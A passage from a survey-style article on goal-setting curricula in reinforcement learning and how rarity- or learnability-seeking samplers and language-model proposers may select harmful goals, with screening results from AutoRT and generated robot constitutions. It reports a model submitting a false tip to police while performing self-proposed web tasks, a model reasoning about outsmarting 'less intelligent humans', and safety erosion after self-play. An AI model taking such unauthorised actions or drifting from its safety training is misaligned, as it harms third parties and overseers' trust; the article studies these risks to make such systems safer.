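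Skew-Fit's uniform limit differs from a difficulty band in two ways. First, a band drops a goal once the agent has mastered it, whereas a uniform sampler keeps setting goals such as breaking glasses even after the robot has mastered them. Second, a designer who can measure the goal space can estimate the hazardous share of goals in Skew-Fit's limit before training starts. In a difficulty band, that share depends on the agent's current abilities, which are hard to predict.

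### Experiments on harmless rare events

None of the Skew-Fit experiments included anything the robot could damage. They do show the sampler finding rare events and turning them into practice.

The first experiment tested the sampler in isolation by pairing it with an almost perfect policy. A simulated point started in one of four connected rooms and moved straight to each goal, with a small random error. The error was too small to carry the point into another room by chance, so it could reach the other rooms only if the goals moved outwards. When the sampler drew evenly from past states, most goals stayed near the start. With Skew-Fit, the goals spread until they were close to uniform over all four rooms, and the entropy rose steadily across nine runs.

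Pong and colleagues then trained the sampler and the policy together on a simulated four-legged robot in a labyrinth. Skew-Fit was the only method that made significant progress. The other goal samplers, including a version of Goal GAN, mostly set goals near the start.

The labyrinth experiment used α = −2.5, well outside the range that the convergence proof covers. In the example with the glass, one round at that setting would aim about 96% of goals at breaking it. In the next round, the exact formula would swing almost all the goals back to "nothing moves". Pong and colleagues' program drew its goals from a record of up to a million past steps, which changes slowly and should damp such swings. Still, a designer can't assume that a working system uses settings the proof covers.

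The closest parallel to the broken glass is a task in which a simulated arm could lift an object. The arm had only camera images as input and got no reward for lifting. With several other methods, the arm picked up the object at a nearly constant rate throughout training, with hardly any increase after the first 100,000 steps. With Skew-Fit, a few chance pickups were enough for the sampler to start setting goals with the object in the air, and the rate of pickups climbed.

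A lifted object is useful, but the sampler chose it because images of it were rare, and images of a shattered glass would be rare too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of accident risks, had already warned more generally that exploration which follows a coherent plan over a long period may do more harm than random actions. A designer can't use the pickup curve to estimate how large the effect would be for a hazard, because the curve reflects both that the arm set more goals in the air and that it became better at reaching them.

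Skew-Fit also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to open a door from images alone. Every seven and a half minutes, Pong and colleagues tested the arm on five goals and judged by eye whether the door had reached the right angle. With Skew-Fit, the arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, reaching a success rate of 95%. The same learning system without the reweighting started to open the door only after five hours. The arm worked within a cube 10 centimetres across, and the door opened to at most 45 degrees. These limits kept most possible accidents out of the goal space, so the sampler could not select them.

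### Always picking the rarest goal

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, took the preference for rarity further. Their sampler, MEGA, tries to maximise the entropy of all the goals that the agent has ever achieved. Adding one more visit to that record raises its entropy most when the visit falls where the record is thinnest. If the agent can be relied on to reach its goal, the best choice is therefore the goal with the lowest density:

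$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g} \; p_{\text{achieved}}(g)$$

In practice, the program draws 100 past achievements at random, discards those that the agent's value network rates as out of reach, and picks the rarest of the rest as the agent's goal. When the agent gets there, it takes more random actions to find states it hasn't reached before.

In the example with the three outcomes, the chance that at least one of 100 draws is a broken glass is

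$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so if the agent can break the glass at all reliably, MEGA would begin by setting that goal in 63% of attempts. Skew-Fit's first round would set it in 7% or 33%, depending on α. MEGA also balances the whole record, which makes up for the past. If a thousand attempts have produced the outcomes 900, 90 and 10 times, it would take 890 more broken glasses to make the glass as common as "nothing moves".

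The method works very well in environments where nothing can break. In one maze, MEGA learned almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method, and a variant learned to stack two blocks with a simulated arm without any demonstrations. These results come from three runs per task.

The block-stacking task also comes closest to showing the problem directly. After about 5 million steps, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate. The simulated table had no walls, and the agent had started to pursue goals off its edge, which were rare in the record and hard to reach. Pitis and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure to judge what is achievable, but they add that such an unconstrained agent "may start to set unsafe goals". They don't report how many of these goals there were. A simulated block does no damage when it falls, but at the bench, pursuing a goal off the edge of the table could leave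 broken glass on the floor.

OMEGA, the variant that remained stable on this task, gradually shifts from exploration to practising the goals that people want the agent to reach. It requires a distribution of those goals, and it draws more of its practice goals from this distribution as the agent's achievements come to cover it. A harmful goal outside the distribution should therefore become less frequent late in training, although the agent may have practised it many times by then.

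Another weakness, which Pitis and colleagues mention, is that the entropy of a continuous goal space depends on the coordinates that describe it. Choosing different features can therefore change which states count as rare, and so how often the agent practises near a hazard, even if the sampler stays the same. This matters for predicting the harmful share.

### Goals from a learned world model

Skew-Fit and MEGA choose among states the agent has already reached or states much like them. Later methods train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and use it to look further ahead.

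*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes LEXA, an agent with two policies, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer gets more reward the more several networks differ in their predictions of the next state. Their predictions differ most in situations they have little data on, so the explorer heads for those. The achiever practises reaching images drawn at random from everything the agent has seen. LEXA trains both policies inside a world model, but also runs both in the actual environment to collect data.

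LEXA's test environments included a simulated kitchen with a burner, a microwave and a kettle. Its average success rate on the kitchen test goals was 37.5%, compared with 0.23% for Skew-Fit. Mendonca and colleagues ran Skew-Fit in its original form, without a world model, so the gap reflects more than the choice of goals.

The explorer is the part of LEXA that favors rare accidents. If the networks have trained on one example of a glass breaking, their predictions of what happens near the next glass will probably differ, and the explorer's reward will be high there. Unlike in Skew-Fit, this effect should fade as the networks learn to predict the outcome, though it is not known how many broken glasses that would take.

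Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, choose goals by what happens after the agent has tried to reach them. Each training episode in their method, PEG, has two halves. The agent first pursues a goal g, ending in some state s_T, and then an exploration policy takes over. PEG simulates this in the world model and picks the goal with the greatest expected exploration value $V^E$:

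$$\max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,V^{E}(s_T)\,\big]$$

The goal doesn't need to be reachable. In a maze, PEG sometimes set goals inside a solid wall because trying to get there led the robot somewhere interesting. A harm filter that checks only the goal would then check a place the robot will never be. It would have to check the predicted end state instead, and the exploration that follows would still go unchecked.

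Hu and colleagues built Skew-Fit's and MEGA's rules into the same world-model system as PEG, which makes the comparison fairer. Halfway through training in an ant maze, PEG had visited the farthest part of the maze about 68,000 times, and MEGA about 3,000. On a task that required stacking three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time and the other methods almost never. This table had walls around it, so the blocks couldn't fall off as they could in the MEGA experiment.

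### Rarity multiplied by reachability

A recent successor, from Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, scores each candidate goal by combining rarity with the chance of getting there:

$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

n_g is roughly the number of times the agent has been near g. V(s, g) ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can reach g from its current state s quickly and reliably. A goal the agent can't reach has a true V of zero, so it scores zero however new it is. The program also checks V during the attempt and picks another goal if V drops below its starting value.

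Yang and colleagues compared SUN with random exploration and with two earlier methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, that measure novelty by disagreement between value networks. SUN performed best on average across about a dozen simulated environments, with 20 runs in each. In two grid worlds where they knew exactly which states were reachable, including V made the selection of unreachable goals about an eighth as frequent as with novelty alone.

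Reachability does little to protect against harm, because accidents are often easy to cause. With the earlier counts of 900, 90 and 10, "glass breaks" outscores "block moves" unless the block goal is more than nine times as reachable. As the arm gets better at breaking glasses, V for that goal rises.

One of the grid worlds contains a room that the agent can enter by accident and never leave. Many safety tests would treat entering such a room as a failure. Yang and colleagues use it to test whether a method detects that goals elsewhere have become unreachable. They score all methods on how widely and evenly they visit the grid, including the trap, and they criticize AdaGoal and DISCOVER for visiting the inside of the trap unevenly.

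### The lack of tests with hazards

No published experiment appears to run Skew-Fit, MEGA or one of their successors in an environment with hazards and count the harmful goals they set. The case that these samplers amplify harm therefore rests on their formulas, experiments with harmless rare events, and the goals located off the table in the MEGA experiment.

Research on the underlying objective has the same gap. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) reports that work on maximising entropy deals almost exclusively with unconstrained agents. The paper's method, which does not use goals, maximises the entropy of the states and actions a policy produces while keeping a cost below a limit. In the three-outcome example, if the glass may break in at most 1% of attempts, the most diverse distribution allowed is 49.5%, 49.5% and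 1%. Its entropy is 1.07 bits, about two thirds of the maximum, and the block moves more often than it would under Skew-Fit.

The most relevant tests come from unsupervised skill discovery, a neighbouring field in which an agent invents a set of distinct behaviours instead of picking goals. According to *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), existing methods may learn to trip and roll, or to go to pitfalls and hazardous areas. To prevent this, the paper trains a network on fewer than eight videos of good and bad behaviour and uses it to adjust the reward. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) used human preferences to steer simulated robots in a room with marked hazards, and most of the resulting skills fitted those preferences. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) added a safety constraint to every skill on a real robot, because some skills, such as falling, can damage it. These researchers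 evidently expect a search for variety to turn up harmful behaviour. But skill-discovery methods reward behaviours for being different from one another rather than weighting goals by rarity, so these results can't provide the missing numbers.

Some designers of goal-setting agents share this concern. *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that an agent exploring by itself in a driving environment could learn colliding as a skill. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) tested goal-conditioned agents where mistakes are irreversible, using a simulated drone and a pole balanced on a cart. Their agent made far fewer mistakes than ordinary goal-conditioned learners, but their method overrides dangerous actions and does not change how goals are chosen.

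### The case for coverage

The researchers who build these samplers have a good reason to want uniform goals. Pong and colleagues assume that the robot knows nothing about its later tasks, in which case the best preparation is to visit as many states as possible. Hu and colleagues likewise note that, as far as their agent can tell during training, any state might be a goal in later tests. LEXA's results in the kitchen show the benefit, since it practised with objects that other methods hardly touched.

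Leaving out every state that looks dangerous would also keep the agent from learning useful skills. A kitchen robot that has never practised with a lit burner may not be able to turn one off.

This argument is weak because it assumes the designer knows nothing about which goals users will want. The designer of a bench robot may not know which block positions users will want, but does know that nobody will ask for a broken glass. Excluding that outcome barely reduces coverage if it takes up a small part of the state space. If it takes up a large part, excluding it reduces coverage more, but a uniform sampler would also spend a large part of its practice breaking glasses. Hu and colleagues themselves expect that in very large goal spaces, unguided exploration is unlikely to succeed in a reasonable time, and that the agent may need some information about the tasks people care about.

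## Goals proposed and screened by language models

A difficulty band or a rarity score treats a goal as a point in a space, and there is no way to tell from the point alone that it represents a broken glass. If goals are sentences or short programs, a language model can both write them and judge whether they are acceptable. The evidence supports the expectation that models trained on human writing will propose mostly sensible, and therefore mostly benign, goals for ordinary tasks in ordinary places, but supports it much less elsewhere.

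### Proposer, checker and selector

Goal-generation curricula that use language models now have three components. A proposer writes candidate goals. A checker, which may be a program or a second language model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. A selector chooses which goals to practise, usually by difficulty or learning progress.

*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes a system in which a language model writes each goal as the code of a reward function, guided by estimates of how learnable and how difficult the goal is. A goal-conditioned agent trains on these goals, and learning progress determines how often each one comes up. In a preliminary comparison that did not assess harm, a higher proportion of the goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system in which language models write new tasks as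 code.

A goal written as code may be harder to screen than one written as a sentence. Suppose the proposer at the bench writes a function that returns 1 when the lowest object in the camera's view is lower than the bench top. Knocking the glass to the floor would satisfy this function, although the code doesn't refer to the glass. A harm filter would have to work out which states earn the reward, because the text alone appears harmless.

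Some goals can't be checked by a program. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that without an observable measure of success, a proposer can't reliably estimate what the learner finds difficult, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. The proposer also tends to favour clean tasks similar to those in its training data. These are probably safer on average, but they teach the learner less, so designers push the proposer towards variety.

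### Proposers rewarded for learnability

Most samplers rank candidate goals with a fixed formula, but a language-model proposer can itself be trained, in which case it learns to write whatever goals earn the most reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to write coding puzzles and to solve them. The only puzzle they supplied was a trivial one to start the process. A round of training works as follows:

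1. The system shows the model some of its past puzzles and asks for a different one, made up of a short Python program and an input.
2. It runs the program to find the correct output and to check that the puzzle is usable.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times. Depending on the type of puzzle, it has to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from examples.
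4. The system checks the answers with Python and trains the model on one reward for solving and another for proposing.

If s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but it pays most for puzzles that the model can barely solve. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and a puzzle solved seven times earns 0.125. If the true solve rate is p and the model makes n independent attempts, the expected reward is

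$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

which for n = 8 is highest at a solve rate of about 26%. Goal GAN's band, by comparison, treats all goals between its two thresholds alike.

A usable puzzle has to run without errors, use no packages from a forbidden list and give the same output when run twice. The package list is the only safety check on the puzzles, and it is meant to protect the computer running them. That is reasonable for small, self-contained programs, few of which could hurt anyone. However, Zhao and colleagues suggest extending the method to the web and even the physical world, where a list of packages would offer almost no protection.

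Puzzles that pass go into a buffer whether or not they earn a reward. The system uses this buffer to fill gaps in later practice and to supply examples for the proposer. A bad task could therefore be practiced again, as with Goal GAN's replay list, and could also lead the proposer to generate similar ones.

The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made examples. Most of the benefit did not depend on training the proposer. In a separate experiment, training only the solver gave an average of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for training both. A designer worried about what a proposer might learn to write could leave it untrained, with a modest loss in performance.

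*Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that proposers rewarded only for difficulty frequently write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that look hard. Its method withholds the reward unless the task is well formed. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) also filters out invalid tasks, and replays only those whose latest solve rate lies within a set window. These checks improve the quality of practice, but a harmful task can still pass them. It can also meet the requirements in a 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that generated tasks be solvable, diverse and matched to the model's current ability.

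*SCOPE* (2026), which applies self-play to open-ended tasks, acknowledges this gap. Its quality gates remove tasks that are badly formed or unrelated to the source documents, but they do not explicitly screen for harmful content. The paper warns that the proposer might write tasks that call for medical misinformation or repeat stereotypes from the source documents, and that the solver would then train on these tasks and could carry the harm into later rounds. It recommends adding a screen for harmful content and monitoring for drift towards harmful topics.

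The best-known warning sign comes from *Absolute Zero*. At training step 132, while reasoning about what puzzle to write, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B planned a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several instances of worrying reasoning from this model.

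This is weak evidence of harmful goals. The model was prompted to write a puzzle that would serve as an IQ test, and the reward favoured puzzles that were hard to solve, so trying to outsmart the solver was close to its instructions. The model added the contempt for humans itself, but the task was still a Python puzzle. The example does show that checking the finished task can miss disturbing reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

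### AutoRT's proposals and rules

The most detailed counts of unsafe proposals come from robotics. In *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), language models proposed tasks for a fleet of real robots at Google DeepMind. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. Each mobile robot had one arm on a wheeled base, and one person supervised three to five of them.

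AutoRT is not a full goal curriculum, because it doesn't choose tasks by success rate and its robots didn't learn as they worked. Its purpose was to collect varied data for training other models. But a curriculum for physical robots would need the same proposal and screening steps:

1. The robot drives to a place with objects in reach.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the scene and lists five objects.
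3. A language model receives the description and a set of rules, and proposes tasks.
4. A second prompt asks a language model to assign each task to one of three ways of carrying it out, or to reject it with a reason.
5. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.
6. The system scores how different the recording is from earlier ones.

A scripted picking routine, a human teleoperator or a learned policy called RT-2 controlled the arm during each attempt. The script made 73,293 attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. The teleoperators made 3,060 and succeeded in 82%, and RT-2 made 936 and succeeded in 4.7%.

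Ahn and colleagues call the rules a robot constitution. The foundational rules adapt the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws: a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey orders, in that order of priority. Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people were more likely to ask for something that endangered the robots than the other way round. The safety rules forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. Further rules exclude tasks that require two arms or involve objects heavier than a book, and an optional last rule contains a person's current instruction.

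The paper's summary of the rules also mentions fragile objects, but the full text has no rule about them, so nothing in it specifically protects the drinking glass at the bench. Before screening, AutoRT proposed lifting a glass from a table and putting it in a dishwasher. It also proposed unplugging a cable from some electronics, which the rules do forbid.

The robots also had protections that did not depend on a language model. They paused if the force on a joint exceeded a limit, and they had an emergency stop button. Unless barriers enclosed the work area, a person had to keep the robots in sight. Staff also removed unsafe objects from the rooms, so ordinary scenes were already safer when the model proposed goals for them.

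The language model's knowledge of everyday objects helped it propose feasible goals. In one test, 62 of its 75 proposals could be carried out, compared with 39 of 75 from a simple program that paired random verbs with visible objects. The program's infeasible proposals included "open keyboard".

### Screening in ordinary scenes

Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that AutoRT proposed in a sample of 64 scenes. They counted a task as suitable only if it was both safe and feasible, so some of the unsuitable tasks were safe but not feasible.

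| | Passed screening | Failed screening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

Of the proposed tasks, 88% were suitable before screening and 93% after it. This supports the expectation that a language model will mostly propose sensible tasks in an ordinary office. But the screening step found only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%) and rejected more good tasks than bad ones. Ahn and colleagues prefer rejecting too many tasks to rejecting too few, which is right for a robot among people, although a curriculum also loses useful practice when good tasks are rejected.

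All 14 unsuitable tasks that passed came from proposals for teleoperators. The prompt for these proposals ruled out "boring pick and place" tasks and called for complex and creative motions. The prompt for the scripted routine allowed only the word "pick" followed by an object. Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to the demand for diversity. This explanation is plausible, but they don't say how many of the 259 proposals each prompt produced, so the error rates can't be compared.

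The teleoperators rejected all 14 tasks. They were the last check on the tasks that most needed one, but they carried out only about 4% of all attempts. If a designer gave the same open-ended prompt to a robot working alone, no one would be there to reject such tasks.

In a small side experiment, a robot announced the diversity score of each recording aloud, and its supervisor rearranged the scene to try to raise the next score. The resulting scenes had crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on top of chairs. People made these changes deliberately and no harm was reported, but the experiment suggests that an agent rewarded for the same score would have an incentive to make a mess of the room.

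### Screening in adversarial scenes

Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes with things the robots should not touch, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks: one without the constitution, one with it, and one that deliberately asked for unsafe tasks. They screened the proposals either with the constitution or with a prompt that left it out.

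| Proposal prompt | Safe proposals | Unsafe ones caught by minimal screening | Unsafe ones caught by constitutional screening | Safe share after constitutional screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately unsafe | 13 of 49 (27%) | 4 of 36 | 34 of 36 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Minimal | 9 of 50 (18%) | 12 of 41 | 35 of 41 | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Constitutional | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 25 of 30 (83%) |

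The paper gives 26 of 39 where this table has 10 of 15. That appears to be a copying error, because the paper also gives 26 of 39 as the safe share after minimal screening of the same proposals. Its other counts imply that 15 proposals were unsafe before constitutional screening and 5 afterwards, a drop of 10. Both fractions are 67%.

The minimal prompt is the fairest test of whether a language model keeps goals benign without being told to. Only 18% of proposals under it were safe, no better than under the prompt that asked for unsafe tasks. This isn't an estimate of how often a model would suggest harm in normal use, because the scenes were chosen to be difficult and a task again had to be feasible to count as "safe". Part of the difficulty is that a task that is sensible for a person can be unsafe for a particular robot. For example, the deliberately unsafe prompt led to a proposal to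 cut a piece of paper with the scissors on the table. Most people would find that reasonable, and the screening step accepted it without the constitution.

Adding the constitution to the proposal prompt raised the safe share to 70%, but the remaining unsafe proposals were harder to catch. Constitutional screening caught 94% of the unsafe proposals from the deliberately unsafe prompt, 85% of those from the minimal prompt and 67% of those from the constitutional prompt. This is probably because the rules in the proposal prompt prevent the most blatant violations, leaving mostly borderline cases for screening. The 67% figure is based on only 15 proposals, but a designer estimating how many unsafe goals get past a filter still shouldn't assume that two prompts containing the same rules fail independently.

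Some judgements were inconsistent. In one scene, constitutional screening rejected moving a fire extinguisher to a safety cabinet because the extinguisher was too heavy, but accepted rotating it to read the label.

### Constitutions generated from data

AutoRT's constitution was short and written by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues argue in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that such a list can't cover the many rare situations in which a robot might do harm, and they generate rules from examples instead.

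Some examples start with a real picture from a robot's or a person's camera. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new picture, along with good and bad instructions for each and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The context matters because picking up the chainsaw may be appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler. Other examples come from hospital injury reports.

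The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model's judgement of an instruction agrees with people's. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than the human-written constitutions or no constitution. Sermanet and colleagues also developed a process that amends rules automatically, which raised one constitution's agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

This is progress on screening, but even in the best result, about one judgement in six differs from the human label. The benchmark also supplies the instructions, so it measures how well a model judges goals, not which goals a proposer under pressure to be diverse would write. The score therefore can't be compared with AutoRT's 55%.

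Sermanet and colleagues found that very short, general constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well intentioned, while long, prescriptive ones hold up better if the model is adversarial or compromised. A short constitution is therefore riskier if the same model is training on its own tasks, since that training may weaken the model's safety.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while performing a task it had proposed itself, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to the police. The model filled in a form there saying it might have information about the murder. The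 police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's written rules barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. The rules didn't mention submitting forms. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and the task is worded much the same whether the form goes to a test server or a homicide unit.

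Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, more than two months after it happened, and told the police on October 7. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such tasks arise, and Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. But it is a clear case of a capable model proposing a harmful goal by itself, and of a sensible-looking list of prohibitions allowing that goal.

### Safety drift after benign practice

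Even if every proposed task is benign, practising them can make the model less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Absolute Zero models before and after they trained on their own puzzles, using HarmBench, which measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, which measures how often it refuses to write malicious code.

| Model | Safe responses on HarmBench, before and after | Refusals on RedCode-Gen, before and after |
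|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Shao and colleagues examined the puzzles and solutions from a run with the smaller coding model and found ordinary programming tasks, with no explicitly harmful content for a filter to reject. When they trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, its safe rate on HarmBench fell further, to 52.25%.

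Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to improve at the tasks weakens earlier safety training. Other researchers have seen similar declines after training on harmless data from people. This study didn't train a comparison model on human-written puzzles, so it can't show whether tasks a model writes for itself weaken safety training more.

They found a similar decline in the safety of SEAgent, a computer-using agent that sets itself harder tasks as it improves. Its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, since the agent also became much better at legitimate tasks. But skill doesn't explain why it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

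Studies from 2026 found the same pattern in agents that improve by storing experience or changing their tools, though these agents do not necessarily write their own tasks. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves completed 47.2% of test tasks, compared with 35.7% for unmodified agents. They also had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, while the unmodified agents had 833 in the same number. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household, using stored experience from benign tasks only. Attacks on the agents succeeded more often soon after they began to learn, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

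Safety training after self-play can recover some of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues briefly trained the smaller general model on a thousand examples from an outside safety dataset, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering 3.25 of the 4.5 points it had lost. This brought back some of the human supervision that self-proposed tasks had removed.

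## Limiting goals to those that can be named, reached and undone

Screening goals for harm requires judging each one, and even the best language-model screens misjudge some. Without measuring harm, a designer can also restrict the features that a goal can mention, discard goals that the agent has no chance of reaching, and stop attempts that the agent could not undo. Researchers developed these limits mainly to speed up learning or to save people work. The limits prevent harm only when they happen to exclude harmful goals.

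### What a goal can mention

In the broadest kind of goal space, a goal is a complete state or camera image, and the agent succeeds only when everything matches. If the goal image shows the block at the left end of the bench and the glass upright, an arm that knocks the glass over on the way fails, as long as the glass fills enough of the picture to affect the comparison. But the goal space also contains pictures of the glass in pieces, and a sampler can choose one of those as the goal.

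A narrow goal space might contain only positions of the block on the bench top. This rules out "glass on the floor" as a goal, but any state with the block in the right place counts as a success, whatever has happened to the glass.

Goals that leave out the glass can still be met when it is broken. Suppose, as an invented example, that the block can be in ten places and the glass can stand in any of ten others or lie broken, which makes 110 possible states. If goals are complete states, 10 of the 110 goals include a broken glass. If goals mention only the block, there are ten goals, and none specifies a broken glass. Each can be met in 11 states, however, including one where the glass is broken, so the arm can still earn full reward in all 10 harmful states.

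A designer can get some of the benefit of both by separating the features that the sampler may vary from the features that have to stay as they were. If φ_v reads the first kind, φ_p reads the second, and s₀ is the starting state, the reward becomes

$$r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\phi_v(s) - g\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \|\phi_p(s) - \phi_p(s_0)\| \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

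where δ is how far the protected features may drift. With the block as the varied feature and the glass as the protected one, the sampler can't ask for a broken glass and the arm gets no reward for breaking one. This design follows from the definitions and not from an experiment, and it has two weaknesses. It protects only what the designer thought to list. Like a moderate penalty, it could also keep "block at the front corner" in a difficulty band and give the arm more practice beside the glass.

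### Goal spaces learned from images

A robot with only a camera has no ready-made list of features, so it has to learn them. Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, used a variational autoencoder modified so that each number in its compressed code tends to correspond to one property of the scene. Researchers call such a code disentangled, as opposed to an entangled code, in which one number might mix the positions of several objects.

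Their simulated arm shared its surroundings with two balls, one that it could grasp and one that moved at random. The program first learned its code by watching scenes that another agent had produced. It then grouped the numbers into modules, ideally one for each object, and picked a module i to practise with probability

$$p(i) = 0.9 \times \frac{\Upsilon_i}{\sum_k \Upsilon_k} + \frac{0.1}{N}$$

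where Υ_i is the learning progress in that module and N is the number of modules. With the disentangled code, the arm explored as efficiently as it did with hand-made features. An ordinary variational autoencoder did not give enough structure for this. Learning progress was high for the ball that the arm could move and low for the other one, so the program had also discovered which parts of the scene it could control.

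Control is a poor guide to harm, since an arm can control a drinking glass about as well as a block. The formula also guarantees every module a share of the goals, at least 5% each when there are two, even if the arm is making no progress there. Disentanglement does let a designer delete the module for the glass, which is impossible when every number mixes the glass with the block. But the modules come without labels, so someone first has to work out what each one represents.

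Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, had people supply the labels. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of images and answer simple questions, such as which image shows the door open wider or the brighter lighting.
2. Neural networks use the answers to learn a code in which separate numbers track the separate factors.
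3. The user picks the factors that matter for later tasks, and the program draws goals as values of those factors alone. It draws them uniformly between the smallest and largest values in the labelled images, or takes them from an image in the agent's own record.
4. The reward is the negative squared distance from the goal, measured in the chosen factors.

The labelled sets contained only 256 or 512 images. On simulated tasks where an arm pushed objects, picked them up or opened a door, the method learned faster than Skew-Fit and two related methods, and its lead grew as the scenes became more complicated. Lee and colleagues also tested Skew-Fit with the new distance measure but its original way of choosing goals. This helped slightly in the harder scenes but fell well short of the full method, so much of the gain came from restricting the goals.

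A restricted goal space can leave out effects on other objects, as the pushing tasks show. Some scenes had red and green objects as distractions, but the final score measured only how far the blue object was from its target. This is a fair measure of pushing skill, but an arm would lose no points for sweeping the red object off the table.

The limits on goal values can also let unsafe goals through. If every labelled image shows the glass on the bench, the uniform draw contains no floor-level heights. But once the glass falls, the program can take a goal from an image of the accident, either directly or through hindsight relabelling. To be firm, the limits must also apply to replayed and relabelled goals, as with Goal GAN's replay list. The limits also form a box, because each factor has its own minimum and maximum. On an L-shaped bench, the box would include the missing corner, where there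 is only floor.

Lee and colleagues warn that badly chosen factors could leave the agent "blinded" to parts of the world. They are concerned about lost performance, but an agent whose factors leave out the glass may perform very well and still break it. They also note that a code learned before training may not suit situations the agent meets later. These could easily include broken glass, if nobody put shards in the labelled images.

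### Goals tied to human purposes

Designers often know what a robot is for before they know which features matter. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose that a robot's self-set goals should come from what people want from it. They worry that a robot guided only by curiosity will waste time and might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

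The framework starts with a purpose, such as having fruit sorted into containers. The robot's own version of the purpose is called a desire. Designers build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot learns others from its users. In a particular kitchen, the robot finds concrete goals that satisfy the desire, such as apples in one basket and pears in another. The purpose assigns a utility, a number for how desirable an outcome is, and the goals inherit it. A purpose of avoiding something assigns a negative utility, so the framework can represent a harm if someone specifies it.

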